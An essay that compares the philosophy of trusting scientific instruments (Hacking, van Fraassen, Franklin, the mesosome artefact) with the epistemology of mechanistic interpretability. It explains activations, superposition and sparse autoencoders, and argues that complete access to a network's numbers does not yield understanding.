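# Complete Access Without Understanding: Trusting Instruments When Every Activation Can Be Read

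## The classic question about instruments, and what is different about a neural network

Scientists use instruments such as microscopes, telescopes, spectrometers and particle detectors to study much of what the unaided senses cannot detect. The epistemology of experiment is the branch of the philosophy of science that studies what justifies believing the results. A reason that justifies believing a result is called a warrant. A warrant has to rule out artefacts, which are results that come from the instrument, the preparation of the specimen or the analysis rather than from the object under study.

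Researchers now also study artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind chatbots and image recognition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the field that tries to explain how these networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Its instruments are programs that operate on numbers, and anyone with a copy of the network can print those numbers exactly, so nothing in the network is too small, faint or distant to record. Researchers still often cannot say what the numbers mean, and it isn't obvious how many of the older reasons for trusting instruments help them.

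### Do we see through a microscope?

In 1981, the philosopher Ian Hacking asked how anyone tells a real structure in a specimen from an artefact when the specimen is invisible without the instrument. He was not asking about the everyday use of the word "see". He returned to the question in the chapter *Microscopes* (1983) of his book *Representing and Intervening*.

Bas van Fraassen held that to accept a scientific theory is to believe only that it is right about what humans can observe, so his view depends on where observation stops. He counted looking through a telescope as observation, because someone who doubts the telescope could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons. He did not count looking through a microscope, because nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at it, and nobody has ever seen a blood platelet with the naked eye. He drew the same line between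 a jet's vapour trail and the track of an electron in a cloud chamber. Someone who sees the trail can look ahead of it and spot the jet, or wait for the jet to land, but nobody can see the electron itself. So nobody can check a microscope by comparing its image with a direct view of the object, as they could in principle with a telescope.

Scientists worried about whether to trust instruments before philosophers did. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and Hacking thinks this was perfectly sensible. Lenses of the time focused red and blue light from the same point in different places, and their spherical surfaces blurred the image further. As late as the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether certain globules were part of living matter, and the globules turned out to be artifacts of the instrument. Better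 optics did not solve the whole problem, because most living material is transparent and biologists stained it with aniline dyes, most of which are strong poisons. A stained cell is usually dead, and it may show damage caused by the staining.

On Hacking's account, having a good theory of how a microscope forms its image plays only a modest part in why we trust the image. Before 1873 microscopists wrongly assumed that a microscope bends light much as a magnifying glass does. Ernst Abbe then showed that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine structures. People had rightly believed much of what they saw before Abbe, and they went on believing it afterwards. Hacking argues that microscopists are convinced mostly by practice, such as pushing a glass needle through a cell wall, injecting fluid, and watching it come out where they put it.

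Hacking's most direct reply to van Fraassen concerns the lettered metal grids on which microscopists mount their slices. A manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The same letters and squares appear through almost any microscope. In this case people know what the invisible object looks like because they made it that way. Hacking says that to doubt the grid one would have to believe in a Cartesian demon of the microscope. That seems right about grids, but it applies to cells only to the extent that a microscope that is accurate on grids is also accurate on living matter, which people did not make to a known design.

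### The warrants, and the errors they guard against

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, thinks Hacking's answer is correct but incomplete. Sometimes only one type of apparatus exists, and sometimes nobody can manipulate the object, as with a radio galaxy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Franklin adds seven strategies to Hacking's two. Here are all nine, with the error each guards against.

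- Intervention. The experimenter alters the specimen and looks for the expected change in the image. This guards against an image that has no real connection with the specimen.
- Agreement between instruments that rest on unrelated physics, as when an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope show the same bodies in a blood platelet. This guards against an artefact peculiar to one instrument.
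- Calibration. A new spectrometer ought to reproduce the Balmer series, a set of hydrogen lines that physicists already know. If it fails, the instrument is probably at fault.
- Reproducing expected artefacts. Chemists who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the substance into an oil paste, and the spectrum of the oil should then turn up on top of the other. This guards against an instrument that misses or distorts what is certainly present.
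- Eliminating other explanations. Scientists who claimed to have detected electric discharges in Saturn's rings had to exclude faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings. The danger here is a genuine signal with the wrong cause attached to it.
- Arguing from the pattern of the results. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced stray spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that go into eclipse and obey Kepler's third law. This guards against taking a malfunction for a discovery.
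- A well-supported theory of the phenomenon. Two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, at about 81 and 80 GeV/c², where theory predicted 82 with an uncertainty of 2.4. A background effect that merely imitated the particle would be very unlikely to land there.
- A well-supported theory of the apparatus, as with the electron microscope. This guards against a mistaken idea of how the instrument turns an object into an image.
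- Statistical argument. In the 1960s particle physicists informally accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance in a given bin 0.27% of the time. They moved to four (0.0064%) when someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year. The error is a fluke.

Franklin does not claim that any of these strategies, alone or together, guarantees a correct result, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can. Some critics doubt that the strategies settle anything by themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists judge an apparatus by whether it gives correct results, but need a good apparatus to know which results are correct. He called this circle the experimenters' regress.

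Most of the errors on the list enter between the object and the record of it. A lens blurs an image, a paste adds its own lines, or a background fluctuation looks like a particle. This suggests that someone with a perfect record would have very little left to worry about. Neural networks let us test this, because we can record every activation exactly.

### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function whose inputs and outputs are numbers. *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes it as many simple operations chained together, working on strings of numbers that represent words. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers and returns a score for each possible next word or piece of a word.

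The chain runs through layers. In the plainest kind of layer, each unit (or neuron) takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule *f* to the sum. A common rule keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Leaving out a constant that real units usually add, the unit numbered *j* computes

*a*ⱼ = *f*(*w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + …)

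where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers and the *w*'s the weights. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights 1.5 and −1. The sum is 3 − 1 = 2, the rule leaves it alone, and the unit passes on 2. That 2 is an activation: a number that the network computes internally while it processes one input. All the activations of a layer, written in a row, form a vector. The networks behind current chatbots contain other operations besides this one, but those are arithmetic too, and one can print out every intermediate result.

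A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program (the machine instructions that a computer executes) and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. The comparison explains why reading the weights reveals so little at first. A compiled program has lost the names and comments that told its programmers what each part was for, and a network never had any.

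That is because training sets the weights, and no person does. The engineers choose the number of layers, the rule *f* and the data. The weights usually start out random. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong its outputs are with a single number *L* (the loss), and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower *L*. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

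*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

with *η* a small step size. This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it over enormous quantities of data. At no point does anyone decide that a certain unit should respond to dogs or keep track of the subject of a sentence. If some unit does so, that is because doing so lowered the loss. Quanta Magazine prints a gardener's version of the predicament: you watered the tomato plant and weeded around it, and you still don't know how it works.

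Anyone who holds a model's weights has complete access, meaning they can read and set every weight, and every activation on any input they run. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders see only the model's outputs.

### Exact observation without understanding

In the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah describes how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons, with limited control over which ones, and can test only a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue. If he misses something the first time, he can go back to exactly the same neurons, which haven't changed. Neuroscientists are still working to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and a finished map would not show how strong each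 connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. A network's file contains all of this information. Different laboratories can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know one unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector, and a colleague elsewhere can examine that same unit.

He also notes that the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. Early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000, counting units that share the same weights as one, so a person can look at all of them.

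Still, Olah admits that a difficulty remains. Researchers can record a neuron's activations perfectly without knowing what the neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to pictures of dog heads. It may detect dog heads, or just an ear, an eye, fur that parts in a certain way, or something else that tends to appear beside dogs. There is no complete list of candidates to test. His remedy is to start from random noise and adjust the image until the neuron responds strongly, so that whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the activation. He adds a caveat about the constraints researchers put on these images to keep them legible.

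Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make this a general claim about the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They write that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point to arbitrarily high precision. Even so, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". They see this as reversing the usual order of science. A physicist observes the world and looks for the mathematics that describes it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the mathematics and runs experiments to find out what it does. They suggest that a physicist in the same position would need to know the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and be able to move each atom at will.

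On their view, researchers still lack the variables that matter in the network's computation. They call these variables features, which are generally not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit features, as physicists posit subatomic particles. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a physicist can posit a particle that doesn't exist. Once someone has proposed a formula for a feature, anyone can calculate it from the activations, so in that thin sense it always exists. The open question is whether the network uses that quantity or whether it is only a convenient summary for the analyst. Complete access therefore rules out artefacts from a bad lens but not those from the analysis.

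The idea that someone could see every part of a thinking machine and still be unable to explain its thinking is much older than computers. Leibniz, in section 17 of *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz defines a perception in section 14 as an inner state that represents many things in one, and such a state need not be conscious. The visitor is therefore looking for representation, as interpretability researchers do.

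They do not share his conclusion, though. Leibniz inferred that no machine can perceive. Paul Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, points out that the mill adds no premise to that inference. It only makes vivid that a strict mechanist has nothing but size, shape and motion to explain perception with. Leibniz himself wrote in a 1702 reply to Pierre Bayle that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible. So a visitor who finds no explanation of perception in the mill may not have known how to look for one.

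### Reading, splitting and interpreting

"Looking inside a network" covers three different steps, and each can go wrong while the others go right.

Reading a number means recording an activation. In the toy unit above, the reading was 2, and there is nothing more to find out about its value.

Splitting the record means deciding which parts to treat as units. If a layer has only two neurons and its activation vector is (3, 1), we can describe the vector neuron by neuron, as 3 of (1, 0) plus 1 of (0, 1), or as 2 of (1, 1) plus 1 of (1, −1). Both sums equal (3, 1), so reading the activations more carefully can't determine which description is better. A decomposition is a way of writing activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts. Researchers have built tools that search for good decompositions, such as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild activations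 from a few active parts out of a long list. Each tool depends on someone's criterion for a good decomposition.

Interpreting a part means saying what it stands for, usually with a label such as "car detector" or "dog head". The difficulty at this step is the one Olah described, and a reasonable part can get a wrong label. A bad split makes the labelling worse, since a part that mixes two things has no single correct label.

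Microscopists have also had to separate these steps, although their trouble with reading tended to hide the other two. A radioautogram is an image that records only where the radioactive atoms in a specimen lie. According to a textbook by E. M. Slayter that Hacking quotes, one generally cannot interpret such an image, however accurate, without laying it over an ordinary photograph of the same specimen. In March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense given what anyone knew about genes at the time. Biologists' idea of the gene was not yet definite enough for any picture, however good, to be a picture of one.

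## Reading activations exactly, and what this does to the case for trusting detection

When a layer of a running network finishes its arithmetic, the program writes the resulting vector of activations to memory, where the next layer reads it. The program normally reuses that memory soon afterward, which erases the vector. To keep the vector, a researcher attaches a short function, called a hook, to the layer. Each time the layer finishes, the hook copies the vector elsewhere, and the next layer continues with the original.

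Reading an activation does physically disturb the memory that holds it. Most computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and reading the bit drains the charge, which the chip then restores. The circuit only distinguishes charges above a threshold from charges below it, so a small leak or fluctuation doesn't turn a one into a zero, and the next layer computes with exactly the same number. Researchers can confirm this by running the same input twice on the same machine, once with the hook that records activations and once without it, and comparing the outputs. Biologists can't make the same check on a stained bacterium, because they can't see how that bacterium would have looked without the stain.

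Mistakes are still possible. A badly written hook can overwrite the vector it should copy, and some research tools load a network in a rewritten form that gives the same outputs but different intermediate values. These are programming problems, and comparing with the original program will expose them.

### An unbroken chain from object to record

In 1982 the philosopher Dudley Shapere proposed a definition of direct observation that does not depend on human eyes. As Ahmed (2025) explains in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, Shapere held that an observation involves a source, a receptor, and something that carries information from one to the other. The observation is direct if nothing interferes with the carrier on the way, a condition meant to ensure that the information arrives unaltered. Shapere's example is the centre of the Sun. Light from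 there interacts many times before it reaches us, so anyone who studies the centre through sunlight has to infer what it is like. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, most likely arrive as they set out, so physicists who capture them on Earth observe the centre directly.

In *Experience Generalized* (2025), the philosopher John Norton similarly argues that the special authority empiricists give experience comes from an unbroken physical connection between us and the thing we want to know about. Human senses were just the best instruments available for making that connection. He thinks Hacking used the wrong standard in asking whether we see through a microscope, since sight is prone to illusions. In ptychography, a form of microscopy, a computer takes many images too blurred to be useful on their own, each slightly displaced, and combines them into a clear picture. Nobody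 sees the specimen through such an instrument, but the picture informs us well about it.

An activation meets both accounts about as fully as anything could. *Shapere on Observation*, a published reply, criticizes Shapere for pairing an absolute definition with probabilistic examples, such as the neutrinos, which only probably arrived unaltered. A program can compare a copied activation vector with the original bit by bit, so activations meet even the absolute definition.

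This gets the researcher very little, which supports Ahmed's objections to Shapere. Ahmed argues that Shapere ends the observation too early, when the carrier reaches the receptor, and so confuses the carrier with the information. Physicists learn about the Sun from a captured neutrino only after much calculation and analysis. Ahmed's counterexample is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Light travelled from the Moon to the telescope without interference, so by Shapere's definition Galileo observed the mountains directly. Galileo had also tested the telescope on objects on Earth and given copies to other people so that they could repeat his observations. His contemporaries still disputed the mountains because they did not accept the assumptions he used to infer them from bright and dark spots, such as that the Moon is made of material like the Earth's.

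Ahmed's point is clearer with neural networks than with Galileo. Someone in 1610 could doubt the telescope as well as the reasoning, but nobody who has a vector of activations doubts the numbers. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, point out that AI researchers ask how a network's internal components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists ask whether those components correspond to something in a brain, such as a particular area. Both groups can have the same vector, but it doesn't answer either question by itself.

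Shapere answered the complaint about inference by calling a conclusion inferential only if there is some specific reason to doubt it, however much calculation lies behind it. This rule gives sensible results for activations, since there is no specific reason to doubt that a unit's activation is 2, but there are several reasons to doubt a label such as "dog head", as Olah's example showed. Ahmed objects that doubt comes in degrees, while directness as Shapere defines it does not. If physicists became as sure of what sunlight shows about the Sun's centre as they are of what neutrinos show, the rule would count both as direct, and "direct" would be little more than a name for confidence.

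Norton's account runs into trouble at a similar place. He counts an unbroken physical link to whatever we want to learn about as experience, and he wants that link to deliver something we can usefully interpret. Copying an activation is experience of the purest kind if we want to learn about the activation itself. But if we want to know how the network distinguishes dogs from cats, the link is just as unbroken and may deliver nothing anyone can interpret.

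### Resolution and noise

Resolution is the size of the smallest detail an instrument can separate from its neighbours, and improving it has taken great effort. Norton discusses the famous image of a black hole's shadow, which no single radio telescope could resolve. Astronomers combined telescopes across the Earth, and several teams then spent two years processing the data.

Nothing in a network is finer than a single activation. Computers round activations, and many networks use 16 bits for each one, which allows at most 65,536 different values. But the next layer computes with the rounded number, so a record of that number is exact.

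Noise was the main obstacle for LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, in 2015. Each of its two detectors has a pair of four-kilometre tubes at right angles. A passing wave slightly stretches one and shortens the other, and LIGO can measure changes as small as a thousandth of the width of a proton. Thermal vibrations in the apparatus are about as large as the effect, so the physicists accept a signal only if the detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, some 3,000 kilometres apart, register closely matching changes. Particle physicists also have to separate signals from noise. *Re-Assessing the Experiment/Observation-Divide* (Boge 2024) reports that they now claim an observation only when a result is at least five standard deviations above background. A bump at 750 GeV once reached 3.9 standard deviations and attracted a great deal of attention before physicists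 dismissed it as a fluctuation.

A recorded activation has no such background. If the recorded value is 2, the unit passed on 2, and none of it came from the surroundings.

Chance can still mislead a researcher who searches for units that respond to a particular thing. Suppose a researcher takes a layer of 4,096 units and a hundred sentences, half of them about dogs, and keeps each unit whose response to the dog sentences differs from its response to the rest by three standard deviations. Even if no unit in the layer has anything to do with dogs, about 11 will pass (0.27% of 4,096), although all 409,600 activations in the search are exact. Franklin's statistical argument therefore still applies, but it now guards against flukes that come from the choice of sentences.

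### The mesosome, and damage by preparation

Preparing a specimen can cause damage that looks like anatomy. The standard example is the mesosome, whose history the microscopist Nanne Nanninga tells first-hand in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). In 1953 two electron microscopists described membranous bodies inside bacteria. In 1960 another named them mesosomes because he had found one in the middle of the cell. Woutera van Iterson, the head of Nanninga's laboratory in Amsterdam, supposed that they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. By the late 1960s, Antoinette Ryter's serial sections had led to a model in which mesosomes attached the DNA to the cell membrane and divided in two so that the duplicated DNA could separate.

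The pictures came from cells that biologists had fixed, or treated with a chemical to preserve their structure, in this case osmium tetroxide. Around 1967 Nanninga began using freeze-fracturing, which needs no fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them in a vacuum, and coats the broken surface with metal to make a replica for the microscope. Yeast cells frozen this way could go on growing after they thawed. Nanninga found no mesosomes in freeze-fractured *Bacillus subtilis*, but they appeared when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

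This is good evidence because only the fixative differed between the two procedures. Nanninga met disbelief, and sometimes open hostility, from other microscopists at conferences, and he softened his real opinion in his 1971 paper, ending it with the mild remark that "some care is needed". According to Nicolas Rasmussen's history of the case, as summarised in *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994), microscopists took micrographs as support for mesosomes for 15 years before they concluded that the preparation had produced them.

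In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) cut thin slices of frozen bacteria without fixing, staining or drying them. The knife damaged the slices severely, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so the microscopists could recognise it and allow for it.

The verdict on mesosomes now needs a qualification. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) froze whole bacteria in liquid ethane and built three-dimensional images from pictures taken at many angles. They found that the inner membrane folds inwards, mostly near the tips of the cells, in shapes that resemble mesosomes. They used no chemical fixative, so osmium tetroxide can't explain these folds. But the folds don't show that the mesosomes of *Bacillus subtilis*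 were real, because *Delftia* is a very different bacterium, with two membranes rather than one.

A hook records a network in its ordinary working state, without a fixative. Comparing results with and without the preparation, for which Nanninga needed a new technique, takes two runs of a program. Experimenters also often face a trade-off between controlling a system and leaving it undisturbed. Boge points out that controlling a system perturbs it and may destroy the subtle effect the scientist hoped to find, so biologists who record the calls of rhinoceroses take care not to disturb the animals. An interpretability researcher can choose every word of the input and still record without disturbing the network.

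Researchers can still choose unrepresentative inputs. An input that no user would ever type, or an image optimized from random noise to activate one unit, may put a network into a state that it never enters in normal use. The activations will be accurate but may be a poor guide to how the network usually works.

### What becomes of the line between observable and unobservable

Van Fraassen never denied that instruments detect things we cannot observe. *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (Kusch, 2015) describes how he later developed this view. He suggests we regard microscopes as engines that create new things to look at, namely images, rather than as windows on an invisible world. He classes these images with rainbows and reflections as "public hallucinations". Anyone can photograph a rainbow, although there is no such object in the sky.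 We can study how a tree's reflection in water relates to the tree because we can see both. With a microscope we see only the image, so van Fraassen thinks we may remain agnostic about whether it copies anything. Kusch stresses that van Fraassen isn't trying to refute people who trust the image and only claims that agnosticism is a coherent position.

Taken literally, activations are unobservable, because the charges in a memory chip are far too small to see and the digits on a screen are an image that an engine has produced. But interpretability researchers aren't studying the charges, since the same network could run on a different chip or on paper. Anyone with the weights can copy them out in ink, do the arithmetic by hand, as in the example 3 − 1 = 2, and check the result against the screen. A network with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process one token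 (a word or piece of a word), which would take about 2,200 years at ten seconds each.

Calculating activations without the instrument would be absurd as a research plan, but nobody has flown to Jupiter to check a telescope either, and van Fraassen asks only that the trip be possible in principle. By the same standard, every activation can in principle be checked without the instrument. A strict follower of van Fraassen could reply that calculating a number isn't perceiving it, since nobody perceives numbers. This seems correct, and his categories fit physical things better than numbers, but it gives no reason to be agnostic about what the numbers are.

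His line was supposed to mark where doubt may reasonably begin, but for networks it no longer does. Doubt there begins with features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to unseen particles, and better eyesight would not let us observe them. His general attitude to theories still applies, since someone could accept that a list of features reproduces every recorded activation without believing that the network itself uses them.

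### The limits of complete access

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call experiments on networks perfectly reproducible. That is true of a network as a mathematical function, but only approximately true of a program running on a machine. Computers round after every step, so the order of additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run large networks split long sums among many processors, and the order of additions can change with the chip, the software, or the number of inputs in the batch.

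Usually only the last digits differ between runs. But when two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. A record is exact for the run it came from, but someone who wants to explain a surprising output may not get the same output again. Many people also run compressed copies of a network, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Readings from these copies are exact, but they describe a slightly different network.

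A more serious limit is that researchers can record activations only for inputs they run. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible inputs of just ten tokens. A computer trying a billion per second would need more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe to get through them all.

The weights determine what happens on every possible input, and for a very small network one can work it out. The toy unit in the previous section has weights 1.5 and −1, so it is active exactly when 1.5*x*₁ is greater than *x*₂. This condition covers every possible input without running the network. No one can write down such a condition for a unit deep inside a large language model, so claims that a unit *never* responds to something usually rest on a sample. If a unit responds to one token in a billion, a researcher who records a million random tokens has about one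 chance in a thousand of seeing it respond.

Sampling is also necessary because the records are so large. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's vector produces 131,072 numbers per token if one vector is stored per layer. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens fill about 262 terabytes, not counting most of the intermediate results inside the layers. After some 24,000 tokens, the length of a novella, the record has as many entries as the human genome has base pairs. Norton uses the genome as an example of a puzzle that only computers could assemble. But the biologists knew what kind of answer they wanted, the order of four chemical letters along each strand. Interpretability researchers mostly have to decide what to keep before they know what they are looking for. They commonly keep the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which can hide what the unit does on other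 inputs.

Finally, companies keep the weights of many of the most capable models private. When a company reports what it found inside such a model, outsiders can't repeat the recording, whereas Galileo's critics could at least look through one of the telescopes he gave away. However exact the recording is, outsiders have to rely on the word of the company or of whichever outside researchers it lets in. Ahmed points out that large scientific collaborations also depend on trust and judgement between people.

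### Does a particle detector also give exact numbers?

One might object that none of this is special to neural networks. Boge describes the raw data of particle physics as lists of numbers that represent the activity in a detector. Anyone can copy those numbers perfectly, and physicists don't worry about whether the stored digits are right. The hard part is inferring the particles from the numbers. On this view, an interpretability researcher with a vector of activations is in the same position as a physicist with an event record, and "complete access" means only that the data are digital.

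The natural reply is that a detector's reading is evidence about a separate event, whereas an activation is part of the process under study. The detector may have recorded the particle's behavior badly or missed it, and altering the record afterwards would not change the collision. The next layer computes from the activation itself, so there is nothing separate that its value could misrepresent.

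This reply answers much of the objection. Getting from the particle to the number is hard, and digital storage comes only at the end. LIGO's data are digital too, and the paper that explains its detector noise and how to extract signals from it has over 150 authors. Interpretability researchers don't have to remove such noise before they can trust a reading of an activation.

This reply covers only claims about activations, though. When a researcher says that an activation of 2 shows that the network has recognised a dog, the researcher is using the 2 as evidence about something else, and the objector's comparison is fair again. People also sometimes use the whole network as an instrument, for instance to find out whether a photograph contains a dog. The activation is then a reading in the old sense, and a cushion may have produced it instead of a dog.

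Years before LIGO detected gravitational waves, astronomers had found evidence for them by using a radio telescope to follow a pair of stars whose orbit was losing energy. Most people call that evidence indirect. As Ahmed relates, the philosopher Elder considered whether one could instead count the pair of stars as part of the detector, which would make the two observations much alike. She decided against it because nobody can intervene on the stars, so nobody can test and calibrate them as they can LIGO. With a neural network, researchers can test both the network and the program that records its activations, and they can move the boundary between object and instrument depending on the question they are asking.

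Even so, physicists and interpretability researchers lack different things. Physicists rarely analyse the raw lists. They first compute the particles' energies, momenta and directions, and sometimes use the conservation of energy and momentum to compute the masses of particles that decayed before reaching the detector. If the result is unclear, they can build a detector that loses less information. Interpretability researchers also compute further quantities from their raw numbers, but a better recorder would only give them the same digits again. They need a reason to prefer one way of computing those quantities over another, but they have no principle as well tested as the conservation of energy to base it on.

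## Splitting activations into parts, and whether a theory of the method can justify the split

The easiest way to split a layer's activation vector is neuron by neuron, because the program already stores one number for each neuron. Sometimes this works well. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly detect one thing, such as a curve. If every neuron did this, researchers could label them one at a time and would hardly need another instrument.

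Few neurons in language models are like that. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An activation of 2 in this neuron might go with a citation or with a line of Korean. A neuron in InceptionV1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to Anthropic's summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, individual neurons have no consistent relation to what the network does.

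In some parts of a network, even the coordinates are arbitrary. A language model begins by turning each word into a vector called an embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply every embedding by an invertible table of numbers *M*, and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, *M*⁻¹, the network computes the same thing, although every recorded embedding has changed. So there is no reason to expect the third number in an embedding to stand for anything. The rule *f*, however, acts on each number separately, so it would give different results in other coordinates. This gives training some tendency to line features up with neurons where *f* is applied, but other pressures can outweigh it.

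### More features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Activity along one of these directions looks like slight activity along others, which is called interference. A network can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, so that any one input contains only a few of them.

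This can happen in a toy network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present with strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31. The readings along the two directions farther away are −0.81, which the rule *f* turns into zero. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading rises to 0.62, and the feature starts to look present too. This seldom happens when features are sparse.

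Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic in other ways.

Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. A network with one neuron, which is either on or off, must predict the next token. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty, but for the other features it can only give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of ⅓, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.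 If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network can always narrow the answer to two tokens and give each a probability of ½, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron that mixes A and B. No decomposition of its activations could separate the two features, because the neuron is in the same state for both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, we should look for a list of directions that is longer than the list of neurons, with only a few directions active on any input. Mathematicians call such a list a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from recorded activations in four steps.

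1. The researcher runs the network on a large amount of text and records one layer's activation vector *x* for each token. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.
2. The encoder computes an activation for each feature, *z* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*). ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, *W* is a table of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are learned constants.
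3. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the features, *x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a learned direction of length 1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to make this loss small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets *λ* to decide how much error to accept in exchange for fewer and weaker features. The directions must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making *d* longer and *z* smaller, without making anything sparser. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent couldn't use it. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops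 the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 features and studied one dictionary of 4,096 closely. Researchers label a feature only after training, by looking at which texts activate it.

### One vector and two decompositions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation vector is (1, 1). A dictionary that contains the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it exactly, with feature activations of 1 and 1. A dictionary that contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) also rebuilds it exactly, with one feature activation of 1.41. The penalty is 2*λ* for the axes and 1.41*λ* for the diagonal, so the loss favours the diagonal. Counting active features also favours the diagonal, which uses one feature instead of two.

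Two networks could be identical up to this layer but differ in the next. In both, the first neuron is active when the text is in French, and the second is active when the text is a question. In one network, separate units in the next layer read each neuron. In the other, the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons. An autoencoder trained on this layer gets the same data from both networks, so it will learn the same dictionary from both. Its use of the diagonal therefore can't be explained by the network's use of the diagonal.

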